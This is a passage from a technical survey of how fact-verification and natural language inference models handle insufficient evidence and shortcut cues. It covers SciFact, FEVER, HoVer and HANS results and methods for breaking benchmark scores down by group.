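The fixed-claim test shows why the perfect recalls in the row for position-biased training look suspicious. It shows the model each of 114 claims twice, first with the evidence that settles the claim and then with insufficient evidence from the same document. To pass the strict version on a claim, the model must give the right SUPPORT or REFUTE label the first time and NEI the second. A model that always answers NEI would be right whenever the evidence is insufficient, but it would fail the strict version on every claim.

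| Model and training family | Right with deciding evidence | Right with insufficient evidence | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBERT, placeholder | 0.599 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SciBERT, position-biased | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.006 |
| SciBERT, random irrelevant | 0.556 | 0.216 | 0.140 |
| SciBERT, BM25 near-miss | 0.529 | 0.482 | 0.289 |
| SciBERT, cited non-rationale | 0.399 | 0.731 | 0.365 |
| RoBERTa, placeholder | 0.401 | 0.503 | 0.137 |
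| RoBERTa, position-biased | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.009 |
| RoBERTa, random irrelevant | 0.091 | 0.956 | 0.079 |
| RoBERTa, BM25 near-miss | 0.135 | 0.763 | 0.050 |
| RoBERTa, cited non-rationale | 0.108 | 0.833 | 0.053 |

After position-biased training, both encoders answer NEI nearly every time and get under 1% of the pairs right. RoBERTa trained on random passages has a recall of 0.956 on the insufficient half but recognizes deciding evidence for only one claim in eleven. SciBERT trained on cited passages has the best result in the table, but still gets almost two-thirds of the pairs wrong.

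DeBERTa shows the same behaviour in one example from Qiu and colleagues, a claim about how T cells form a contact called the immunologic synapse. After position-biased training, the model answered NEI with both passages, and it gave the correct label a probability of 0.001 even when it had the deciding evidence. Yet this model had an NEI-F1 of 1.000 on its matched test, so it never answered NEI there when the evidence decided the claim. Length is again the likely reason. If the deciding evidence in the fixed-claim test is also only a sentence or two, a model that treats short evidence as insufficient will answer NEI.

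The test also measures how much the probability of the correct SUPPORT or REFUTE label drops when insufficient evidence replaces the deciding evidence. For DeBERTa, the average drop was between 0.017 and 0.124, depending on the training family. The probability should fall, but these drops are small for a change that should make the label wrong. The two passages can also differ in length and style, so the drops don't show that the model responded to the missing information.

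### A language model before and after fine-tuning

The encoders could hardly distinguish SUPPORT from REFUTE, so placeholders may mislead only weak models. Qiu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters that Alibaba released in 2024.

Qwen, which was prompted but not trained on the task, did far better than the encoders. Its macro-F1 over the five tests was 0.725, and its NEI-F1 was 0.845 on the easy families and 0.793 on the two hard ones. It recognized 96.3% of the 54 human-checked examples.

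Some of that recall comes from Qwen answering NEI too often. It gave that answer 45.3% of the time, although only 34.5% of the examples are NEI, and it answered REFUTE 9.3% of the time, although 22.6% are REFUTE. Its F1 on REFUTE was 0.532. Together, these figures imply that about 91% of its REFUTE answers were right but that it identified only about 38% of the refuted claims.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen in three ways with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. All three versions used the same 831 training examples, except that the evidence in the 294 NEI examples was all placeholders, a mixture of BM25 and cited passages, or a mixture of all five families. The results are averages over five seeds.

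| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | NEI-F1, placeholder test | NEI-F1, BM25 and cited tests | Recall on the 54 checked examples | REFUTE-F1 | Right on both halves of the fixed-claim test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 | 0.535 |
| Trained on placeholders | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 | 0.126 |
| Trained on BM25 and cited passages | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 | 0.653 |
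| Trained on all five families | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 | 0.654 |

Placeholder training nearly eliminated an ability the model already had. Recall fell to 0.011, which is about three correct answers out of 270 across all five runs. Average NEI-F1 on the other easy families also fell, to about 0.34. F1 on REFUTE rose, so a developer who checked only the placeholder test and the REFUTE score would have seen only improvement.

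Training on varied examples largely avoids the problem, as it did for the encoders. Neither model trained on a mixture matches the prompted model's recall on the 54 examples, but lower recall goes with a better model here. The version trained on all five families answers SUPPORT, REFUTE and NEI in almost exactly the right proportions and gets more of the fixed-claim pairs right than the prompted model does.

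This experiment isolates the cause better than the encoder matrix does because the claims, the number of examples and the other labels' evidence are identical in all three versions. Its main limitation is that it covers a single language model. Qiu and colleagues planned to include Llama 3.1 8B but dropped it because listing the labels in a different order changed its NEI-F1 by up to 0.222, compared with up to 0.032 for Qwen.

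Qwen's caution may not carry over to other set-ups either. *Veri-R1* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train models for claim verification, reports that the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had notably poor NEI recall and wrongly labelled many NEI cases REFUTE, whereas in the SciFact tests it gave that label too rarely.

### The FEVER and HoVer controls

Qiu and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on two Wikipedia datasets. On a subset of FEVER they used simple classifiers based on TF-IDF word weights. These are the NEI-F1 scores of the version that reads both the claim and the evidence:

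| Trained on | Placeholder | Random irrelevant | BM25 near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.237 | 0.476 | 0.414 |
| BM25 near-miss | 0.614 | 0.327 | 0.373 |

Only the top row of the FEVER table repeats the SciFact result. Training on random passages gave a better score on BM25 near-misses than training on BM25 near-misses did, and it transferred poorly to placeholders, where the SciFact model had scored 0.995. A logistic regression trained on near-misses using only length and word-overlap features scored 0.406 on the BM25 test, beating the classifier that used the words themselves. The FEVER results therefore support the claim that placeholder training fails on real passages, but they don't support the idea that training on hard examples fixes the problem. The classifiers may be too crude to show such a benefit.

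The HoVer control uses missing-hop evidence and has 7,978 test examples. A model trained on placeholders again had an NEI-F1 of 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on missing hops. For the claim about Brett Herron's rugby team, it gave SUPPORT a probability of 0.981 although one of the required facts was absent. Overall, it labelled 43% of the missing-hop examples SUPPORT and 57% REFUTE, so false support isn't always the more common error. Training on missing hops raised NEI-F1 on missing hops to 0.835, and the model still scored 0.973 on placeholders.

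No one checked the HoVer examples by hand. Atanasova and colleagues found that evidence often remains sufficient after a deletion, so some of the HoVer labels are probably wrong. Wrong labels could make 0.835 too high or too low, but they could hardly explain why a model never answers NEI on the missing-hop examples.

### Newer models and other datasets

The evidence for the full matrix comes from one dataset, encoders from 2019 to 2021, and one language model from 2024. The placeholders are also artificial, and Qiu and colleagues chose them as an extreme case. Few developers would knowingly train on placeholders alone, though FEVER's blank evidence fields make it possible to do so by accident. Random passages are a more realistic case, since Thorne and colleagues trained a baseline on them.

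The closest independent check uses a newer model without training it on any family. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 9B on 193 claims from FEVER and its adversarial successor, FEVER 2.0. The system first searched two small collections of about 50 passages, built from the annotators' evidence, and then all of Wikipedia.

| Claims answered correctly | Small collections | Full Wikipedia |
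|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT and REFUTE (128) | 101 | 101 |
| NEI (65) | 49 | 14 |
| All (193) | 150 | 115 |

Accuracy fell from 78% to 60%, and the whole net loss was on NEI claims. In the small collections, 39 of the 65 NEI claims had no passage on their subject, and the system got only one wrong. The other 26 had passages that belonged to a related claim, and it got 15 wrong. Wikipedia covers so many subjects that, with the full collection, almost every NEI claim came with related text. The system showed the same weakness on 714 claims the team hadn't used before, getting 67 of 238 NEI claims right.

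This is the easy/hard gap in a working search system. The mix changed because the developers enlarged the collection, which is the reason one would expect in practice. But Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the extra SUPPORT and REFUTE verdicts were justified. FEVER's annotators missed some evidence in Wikipedia, so a few of those verdicts may be correct even though they contradict the labels.

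In a better-controlled experiment, *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) asked language models which specific disease a drug treats. Some of the pages provided gave only a broader category, such as hyperlipidemia when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia, and others didn't mention the disease at all. Neither kind of page has enough information to answer the question, and the models could choose "Not enough information to tell". Qwen2.5-7B did so for 83.8% of the questions with pages that didn't mention the disease, but only 55.3% of those with pages that gave the broader category. The gap was almost the same for a 14-billion-parameter version, at 85.6% and 58.6%.

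Those questions differed between the groups, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited the pages for 130 questions whose answer the page originally named. In one version they deleted every sentence with the answer, and in the other they replaced the answer with its broader category. The models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often when the page gave the broader category. Unlike the fixed-claim test, this comparison uses the same question with two insufficient passages, so the difference comes from the partial information. This is strong evidence that related but incomplete text makes models more likely to answer, at least for models of this size given a list of tempting options.

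Larger commercial models show a similar gap on legal citations. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations and either swapped in a different case or changed only the page number within the same case. Fourteen model configurations had to decide whether the cited text supports the sentence that cites it. They caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, one of the better configurations, missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

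Verma used only two labels, so these aren't NEI scores. A neighbouring page can also sometimes support the same point. Three legal analysts agreed with the constructed labels in 84% to 88% of cases, in a sample of only 23 citations per dataset. With those caveats, text from the right document is the hardest test here, whereas it was one of the easiest for DeBERTa.

Newer systems with high recall on insufficient evidence (NEI) can still be too cautious. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) found that, on claims derived from SciFact, GPT-5.4 recognized 81% of NEI examples but also labelled 33% of supported claims NEI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error more often, labelling 34% of NEI examples supported. It recognized 56% of NEI examples and 81% of supported claims. The older GPT-4 had more even recall, at 81% on supported claims, 86% on contradicted claims and 74%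 on NEI examples.

A larger model can do worse than a smaller one. In a second study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed set of passages for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. A 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged only 156 correctly. The larger model declined to give a verdict far more often and was no more accurate when it gave one. When the team left only passages written for other claims, which is much like giving random irrelevant evidence, the systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, and they may have already learned some of the answers.

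Two broader studies of when models decline to answer found similar results. *AbstentionBench* (2025) covers 20 datasets and finds that no model is consistently best across them, and that training after pretraining generally makes models better at abstaining, except when the context leaves a question underspecified. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered answerable questions and their passages in six ways, such as removing a key fact or adding a contradiction, and tested over 30 models. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. The best model scored 73.0% with a single document, and no model exceeded 47.4% with several. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it could have answered.

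## Breaking scores down by sentence type in natural language inference

Placeholder markers reveal the NEI label, and natural language inference (NLI) had a similar problem some years earlier. There, the labels were revealed by crowd workers' writing habits rather than by inserted markers. From 2018 on, researchers split NLI scores in several ways to find out how much models relied on such cues.

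### Guessing the label from one sentence

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the Stanford NLI test set correctly, although a model that sees only one of the two sentences should do little better than guess. Always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later dataset that covers ten genres of English, the classifier scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

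Workers who needed a contradiction often used "no", "nobody" or "never". For an entailed sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, and for a neutral sentence, they added a reason or purpose. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since in the sample captions about two dogs, the entailed one contains "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral one ends with "to catch a stick".

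Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set in two. Examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right became the Easy subset, and the rest became the Hard subset. They scored three full NLI models on both (accuracy in %):

| Model | SNLI, all | Easy | Hard | MNLI, all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
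| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but their scores differ more on the Hard examples. On MNLI, DIIN leads decomposable attention by 2.3 points on Easy examples and 8.3 points on Hard ones.

Hard examples still contain cues. If every contradiction containing "no" goes into the Easy subset, then "no" becomes a sign of entailment or neutral in the Hard subset. The split also depends on another model's mistakes, and the Hard subset probably has a higher proportion of ambiguous or mislabelled examples, which would lower any model's score.

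Fact verification has the same weakness. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, a widely used text encoder, on FEVER claims without evidence. The model chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. FEVER's annotators had often made false claims by adding a negation, and 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims were in refuted ones. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), another encoder, RoBERTa, scored 61.5% from claims alone and 88.9% with evidence, so evidence helps, but much of the score doesn't depend on it.

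Schuster and colleagues wrote new examples instead of sorting existing ones. They took 239 pairs of claim and evidence and wrote a second pair for each, with the same label but the opposite facts. One original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, with evidence that supports it. In the new pair, he is American in both the claim and the evidence. Matching each claim with the other's evidence gives two more pairs, both refuted. Every claim occurs once as supported and once as refuted, so a model that ignores the evidence can't score above 50% on the complete set of 956 pairs. On the pairs they added, BERT's accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims. NSMN, the leading system in the FEVER competition, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

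They left NEI out because such examples "are easy to generate".

Having language models write the examples doesn't remove the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis also reach high accuracy on NLI data written by language models. Different models seem to leave similar cues.

Newer models can also recover many MNLI labels when the nouns are removed from the input. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance on MNLI without the nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI kept 72%. On RTE, an older inference test, RoBERTa kept only 19% and GPT-4o 48%, so newer models don't consistently depend less than RoBERTa on the remaining words.

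### Splitting by label and negation

A cue such as "never" helps a model on some examples and misleads it on others, and an average score shows only the net effect. To separate these cases, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MNLI into six groups by its three labels and by whether an example contains a negation word (nobody, no, never or nothing). The smallest group, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of their 206,175 training examples.

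BERT's test accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% on its worst group. Its training accuracy was at least 99.9% on every group, so it had memorized the rare training examples without learning to classify new ones like them.

Sagawa and colleagues tried to fix this by training for the worst group, a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimization). Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on group $g$ of a model with weights $\theta$, group DRO looks for

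$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Group DRO alone barely helped, raising worst-group accuracy only to 66.4%. A model that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss on any group, so group DRO has no high-loss group to focus on. When training stopped early, before the model had memorized everything, group DRO reached 77.7% on the worst group and 81.4% on average. Ordinary training with early stopping scored 66.0% and 82.8%. Group DRO was therefore almost 12 points better on the worst group and 1.4 points worse on average, and a reader who saw only the averages would have picked the model with ordinary training.

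In a retest with the same six groups, *UNMASK* (2026) reports that the worst group was neutral examples with a negation word, on which BERT scored 62.1%. A model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction would do badly on these examples. In fact verification, the same mistake would mean reporting an undecided claim as refuted. The group has only 87 examples in the development set, though, so a score of 62% is uncertain by about ten points either way. Three training methods tied at 77.01% for RoBERTa because each got an average of 67 of the 87 right.

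### HANS: three shortcuts and thirty templates

Sagawa and colleagues sorted sentences that already existed. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built sentences to test particular shortcuts. Their test set is called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), and it covers three rules that a model might use to predict entailment:

| Shortcut | A premise entails... | Right | Wrong |
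|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The judge called the lawyer → The lawyer called the judge |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced → The doctor resigned |

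Each rule is a special case of the one above it. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates, or construction families, for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with nouns and verbs 1,000 times, producing 30,000 examples.

They expected models to learn these rules because MNLI's training data reward them:

| Shortcut | Examples that support it | Examples that contradict it | Rule is right |
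|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

(Each row includes the ones below it.) A model may not learn much even from the 261 contradicting examples. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when "I don't care" is followed by "I care". A model can get those right with a second shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever a negation disappears.

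McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The HANS figures below are averages of the scores they report for each shortcut:

| Model | MNLI | HANS overall | Entailment half | Non-entailment half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 50% | 99% | 2% |
| ESIM | 77% | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 51% | 95% | 6% |
| BERT | 84% | 55% | 97% | 12% |

These models were almost always right on one half of the examples and almost always wrong on the other, as expected if they relied on the shortcuts. The overall score of 50% doesn't show this pattern, because guessing would give about the same score.

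BERT's 12% is an average over very different templates. BERT was correct about half the time on sentences where a clause follows "if" or "unless" and so need not be true, and 39% of the time on sentences with conjunctions. On subject–object swaps, such as the judge and lawyer example, it scored zero. Other work had shown that the same pretrained BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to training data that doesn't show how this distinction affects inference.

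They tested this explanation by adding 30,000 sentences built from the HANS templates to the training data. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.4% against 84.1%). When they left some templates out of training, the results were mixed. BERT did well on unseen sentences that start with an adverb such as "probably" or "certainly". But when the only passives in training were non-entailed, it scored 0% on entailed passives, presumably because it had learned a new shortcut, that passives are never entailed.

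Methods for removing shortcuts still leave models weak on some parts of a test set. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the best BERT model on HANS, with help from hand-made features that describe the shortcuts, scored 69.8% overall but 38.7% on the worst of the six parts.

### What HANS loses by merging two labels

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral because the difference was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral. But most readers would assume that the help went only one way, which suggests contradiction. The models still chose among three labels, and either contradiction or neutral counted as non-entailment.

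Merging neutral and contradiction into a single non-entailment label makes the HANS labels more reliable, but it removes the distinction that corresponds to REFUTE and NEI. A model that identified every entailed sentence and called all the others contradictions would get full marks. HANS can measure the equivalent of false support, but not whether a model recognizes that a premise leaves a question open.

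Merging neutral and contradiction into one non-entailment label also changes the scores that guessing produces. A model that picks one of the three original labels at random will be right on 33% of the entailment half and 67% of the non-entailment half. It averages 50%, the same as a model that always answers entailment.

### One hundred runs of the same model

BERT's score of zero on subject–object swaps came from a single training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) repeated the training 100 times, starting each run from the same pretrained BERT and using the same MNLI data. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

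On MNLI's development set, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also mostly agreed on individual examples: of the 9,815, all runs got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. On HANS, all runs still did well on the entailment half. The largest differences were on non-entailed examples of lexical overlap:

| Sentence type | Example | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
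| Subject–object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The student met the author who the judge advised → The author met the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
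| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

To one decimal place, accuracy on swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

The ordinary test couldn't show these differences because it came from the same process as the training data and contains hardly any such sentences. Only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training examples contradict the lexical-overlap rule. If the development set has the same proportion, that is six or seven examples out of 9,815. A run that got all of them right would score 0.07 points higher than a run that got them all wrong, while the 100 runs differed by up to 1.2 points for other reasons. Runs also fit the training data about equally well whether or not they handle swaps well, so which kind of model training produces is largely a matter of chance.

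This qualifies the first HANS result. Someone who trained BERT once and got 0% on swaps might conclude that BERT can't learn them from MNLI, and someone with a luckier run might conclude that it mostly can. Both would be generalizing from a single run. The failure on passives is more consistent, since no run got more than 4%, and two of the subsequence templates never exceeded 5%. Researchers need several training runs to learn much about an architecture from a breakdown by sentence type, but for someone who plans to use a finished model, the relevant scores are that model's own.

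### Are template sentences a fair test?

HANS includes the sentence "The senators paid in the office danced", which hardly anyone would write. If such sentences are unnatural and rare, failing on them may have little effect on a model's usefulness.

HANS can't estimate everyday accuracy, because it was designed so that half its examples contradict the shortcuts it tests. Answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words is right 89% of the time in MNLI's training data and 50% of the time on HANS. Neither figure measures how often that shortcut would be right in a newspaper or a medical record.

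HANS tests whether a model has learned a rule. Someone who knows that a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor will reject the swapped sentence, however rarely it comes up. Plain, repetitive sentences help here because a failure can't be due to odd vocabulary or missing background knowledge. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in either order. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the test needs.

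People can do the task, though not perfectly. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%. The 95 crowd workers who remained after the researchers excluded 105 others for failing simple check questions averaged 76%. Workers from the same platform had scored 92% on MNLI. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed sentences (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they weren't relying on the shortcuts that the models used.

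The objection does apply to some templates. "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" leads many readers to think at first that the actors presented the doctors, and psychologists have found that people often keep such a misreading even after finishing the sentence. We learn less from a model's failure on this sentence than from a failure on "The doctor visited the lawyer".

The same errors occur in natural text. In one MNLI example, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis is that he borrowed Whitebelly. All 100 BERT runs got this example wrong.

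### What newer models score

Size alone didn't solve HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA's 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% with only instructions and 73.2% with several solved examples in the prompt. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, which did poorly without examples and much better with even one. They also found almost no HANS sentences in the training data of two models they had built themselves, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the gains in those models.

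These are overall scores. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, give the results for each shortcut. The scores below are for prompts without examples, and the first two columns are averages of their figures:

| Model | Overall | Entailment half | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 96% | 100% | 74% | 80% |
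| Mistral 7B | 68% | 54% | 96% | 74% | 76% |
| Llama 2 13B | 57% | 98% | 42% | 6% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 56% | 69% | 41% | 54% | 35% |

GPT-4 got all the lexical overlap sentences right, while BERT averaged 28% on them over 100 runs. GPT-4 did worst on subsequences, which include the sentences that people misread.

The two Llama models have nearly the same overall score, but the smaller one almost always answers entailment, while the larger one errs on both entailed and non-entailed examples. Mistral errs in the opposite direction from the smaller Llama, rejecting almost half of the true entailments. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on non-entailed constituents from 80% to 94% but lowered it on non-entailed subsequences from 74% to 61%, so a change of prompt can help one sentence type and hurt another.

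Few papers since then break down HANS scores for large models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports only an overall score, 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The model could be guessing, or answering "entailment" nearly every time, as BERT did.

Other tests suggest that the strongest models can now follow the form of an argument very reliably. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), models judged whether a conclusion follows from two premises, regardless of how believable it is. Six models scored above 95%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6%. Some smaller models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, were swayed by believability. However, syllogisms use a few fixed patterns and test less grammar than HANS.

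A newer kind of test uses grammatical constructions. Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared sentences with the same grammatical pattern but different meanings. For example, the hammering makes the metal flat in "He hammered the metal flat", but the buying doesn't make the apples fresh in "I bought the apples fresh". The first experiment has 435 items on eight familiar constructions, and the second has 99 on look-alikes such as the apples sentence. The premises come from real text, which partly addresses the complaint about artificial sentences, although the hypotheses still follow templates.

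| | Familiar constructions | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1-preview | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| Humans | 90% | 83% |

GPT-4o got almost all sentences like the one about the metal right. But when told that someone bought the apples fresh, it answered that this contradicts the apples being fresh before the purchase. Giving it three solved examples raised its score on familiar constructions to 96% but left its score on look-alikes at 57%.

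Across all items, GPT-4o and o1-preview both score about 82%, which hides their 12-point difference on look-alikes. With 99 items, that difference could be chance. The gap between GPT-4o and the human score is less likely to be chance, although the human score only measures how often a second member of the team agreed with the first one's labels. All the models date from 2024, so newer ones may do much better.

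*Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial, 2025) introduced a larger test of eight English constructions, with 80,000 sentences. Leading models scored 88% on natural examples and 64% on adversarial ones, and did worst on the most abstract patterns, which have few fixed words. Fine-tuning on part of the data raised scores by up to 9%. Because a model helped filter the sentences for difficulty, some of the 24-point drop may reflect which examples were kept.

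## How often a breakdown changes the conclusion on broader benchmarks

Most benchmarks for language models test far more than whether one text supports another. They mix questions on subjects such as law, physics and history, and when researchers break down the scores, they usually do so by subject or skill rather than by how the questions were built. These breakdowns give a better idea of how often an average is misleading, because hardly any of these benchmarks were designed to expose a particular shortcut.

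A breakdown can change conclusions about how good a model is, which of two models is better, what a model fails at, and whether a gain is real, and it can change one of these without changing the others. When Gururangan and colleagues split NLI tests into easy and hard examples, all three models scored much lower on the hard ones, but their ranking stayed the same. With FEVER's baseline, however, changing where the evidence came from reversed the ranking of two versions of a classifier.

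### How good a model is

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure called Harmony, meant to show whether a model's average score is representative of its scores across a benchmark.

The calculation starts by grouping the questions. Two questions tend to end up in the same group if the model spreads its probability over possible answers in a similar way for both. An algorithm tries between 2 and 20 groups and keeps the number that separates the questions most cleanly. For group $i$, let $w_i$ be its share of the questions and $a_i$ the model's accuracy on it, with $\mu$ for overall accuracy and $k$ for the number of groups. Then

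$$K_i=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right) \qquad p_i=\frac{w_iK_i}{\sum_j w_jK_j} \qquad H=-\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

$K_i$ is 1 for a group whose accuracy equals the average and shrinks towards zero for groups far from it. The constant $b$ sets how fast $K_i$ shrinks. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the groups' accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02, so it is larger when the accuracies are more spread out. The last formula is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is distributed. Harmony is 1 if every group has the same $p_i$ and near 0 if one group has almost all of the total.

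We can try this on the two models with identical confusion matrices. Model A gets every easy NEI example right and every hard one wrong, while model B gets 80% of each kind right.

| Mix of NEI examples | Harmony, model A | Harmony, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the uneven mix, Harmony separates the models as it should. Model B's average describes both groups perfectly, but its Harmony is still below 1 because the groups differ in size. On the even mix, model A gets a Harmony of 1.00 even though its average of 50% describes neither group, because both groups are equally far from the average and so get equal weight. Such exact symmetry is unlikely with many groups, but a model with high Harmony can still have a failing group.

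Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2) on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, and it varied widely between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, which generally raised Harmony. They cut between 5% and 50% of each benchmark, with larger cuts where Harmony was low. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about short passages, but it shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, and often by more than chance would explain.

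When the team cut the same share of questions from every benchmark, from 10% up to 50%, those with low Harmony still shifted more. PubMedQA's larger shift therefore probably wasn't just because it lost more questions. A PubMedQA score depends heavily on which questions happen to be common in it. The score after the cuts isn't necessarily the right one, since both the original and the reduced set may not resemble the questions that doctors or patients ask.

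A more serious worry is that the groups come from the model's own predictions. Grouping examples by a model's mistakes would always produce large differences between groups, and grouping them by its predictions is close to doing that. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with groups based on a separate measure of text similarity. The two sets of Harmony scores had a correlation of 0.90 and differed by 0.11 on average, so the broad pattern holds, but individual scores are only approximate.

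A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to what its average measures. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions in ten languages. A language model labelled each question by subject, skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. Of the English questions, 65.1% were labelled with a subject outside their benchmark's advertised scope. For example, one test of how well models use software tools includes questions on historical basketball rosters. Labelling errors explain some of the mismatch, since the model assigned the right subject in only 87% of checks, but they can't explain most of it.

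Differences in subject mix matter most when people compare scores across tests. More than half of the questions in MMLU, a widely used English exam-style benchmark, are about the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of those in its Korean counterpart, KMMLU, are about science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A model that scores lower on KMMLU than on MMLU may be weaker in Korean or just weaker in those technical subjects.

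To measure the effect of subject mix alone, BenchHub repeatedly drew 1,000-question tests from the same pool in four ways. One method drew at random, one balanced the subjects, and two copied the subject mix of existing benchmarks. A model's average score varied across the four methods by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, with maximums of 5.0 and 7.3. A plausible change in subject mix therefore matters about as much as sampling error, which is about three points either way for a model that gets 60% on a single 1,000-question test.

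### Which of two models is better

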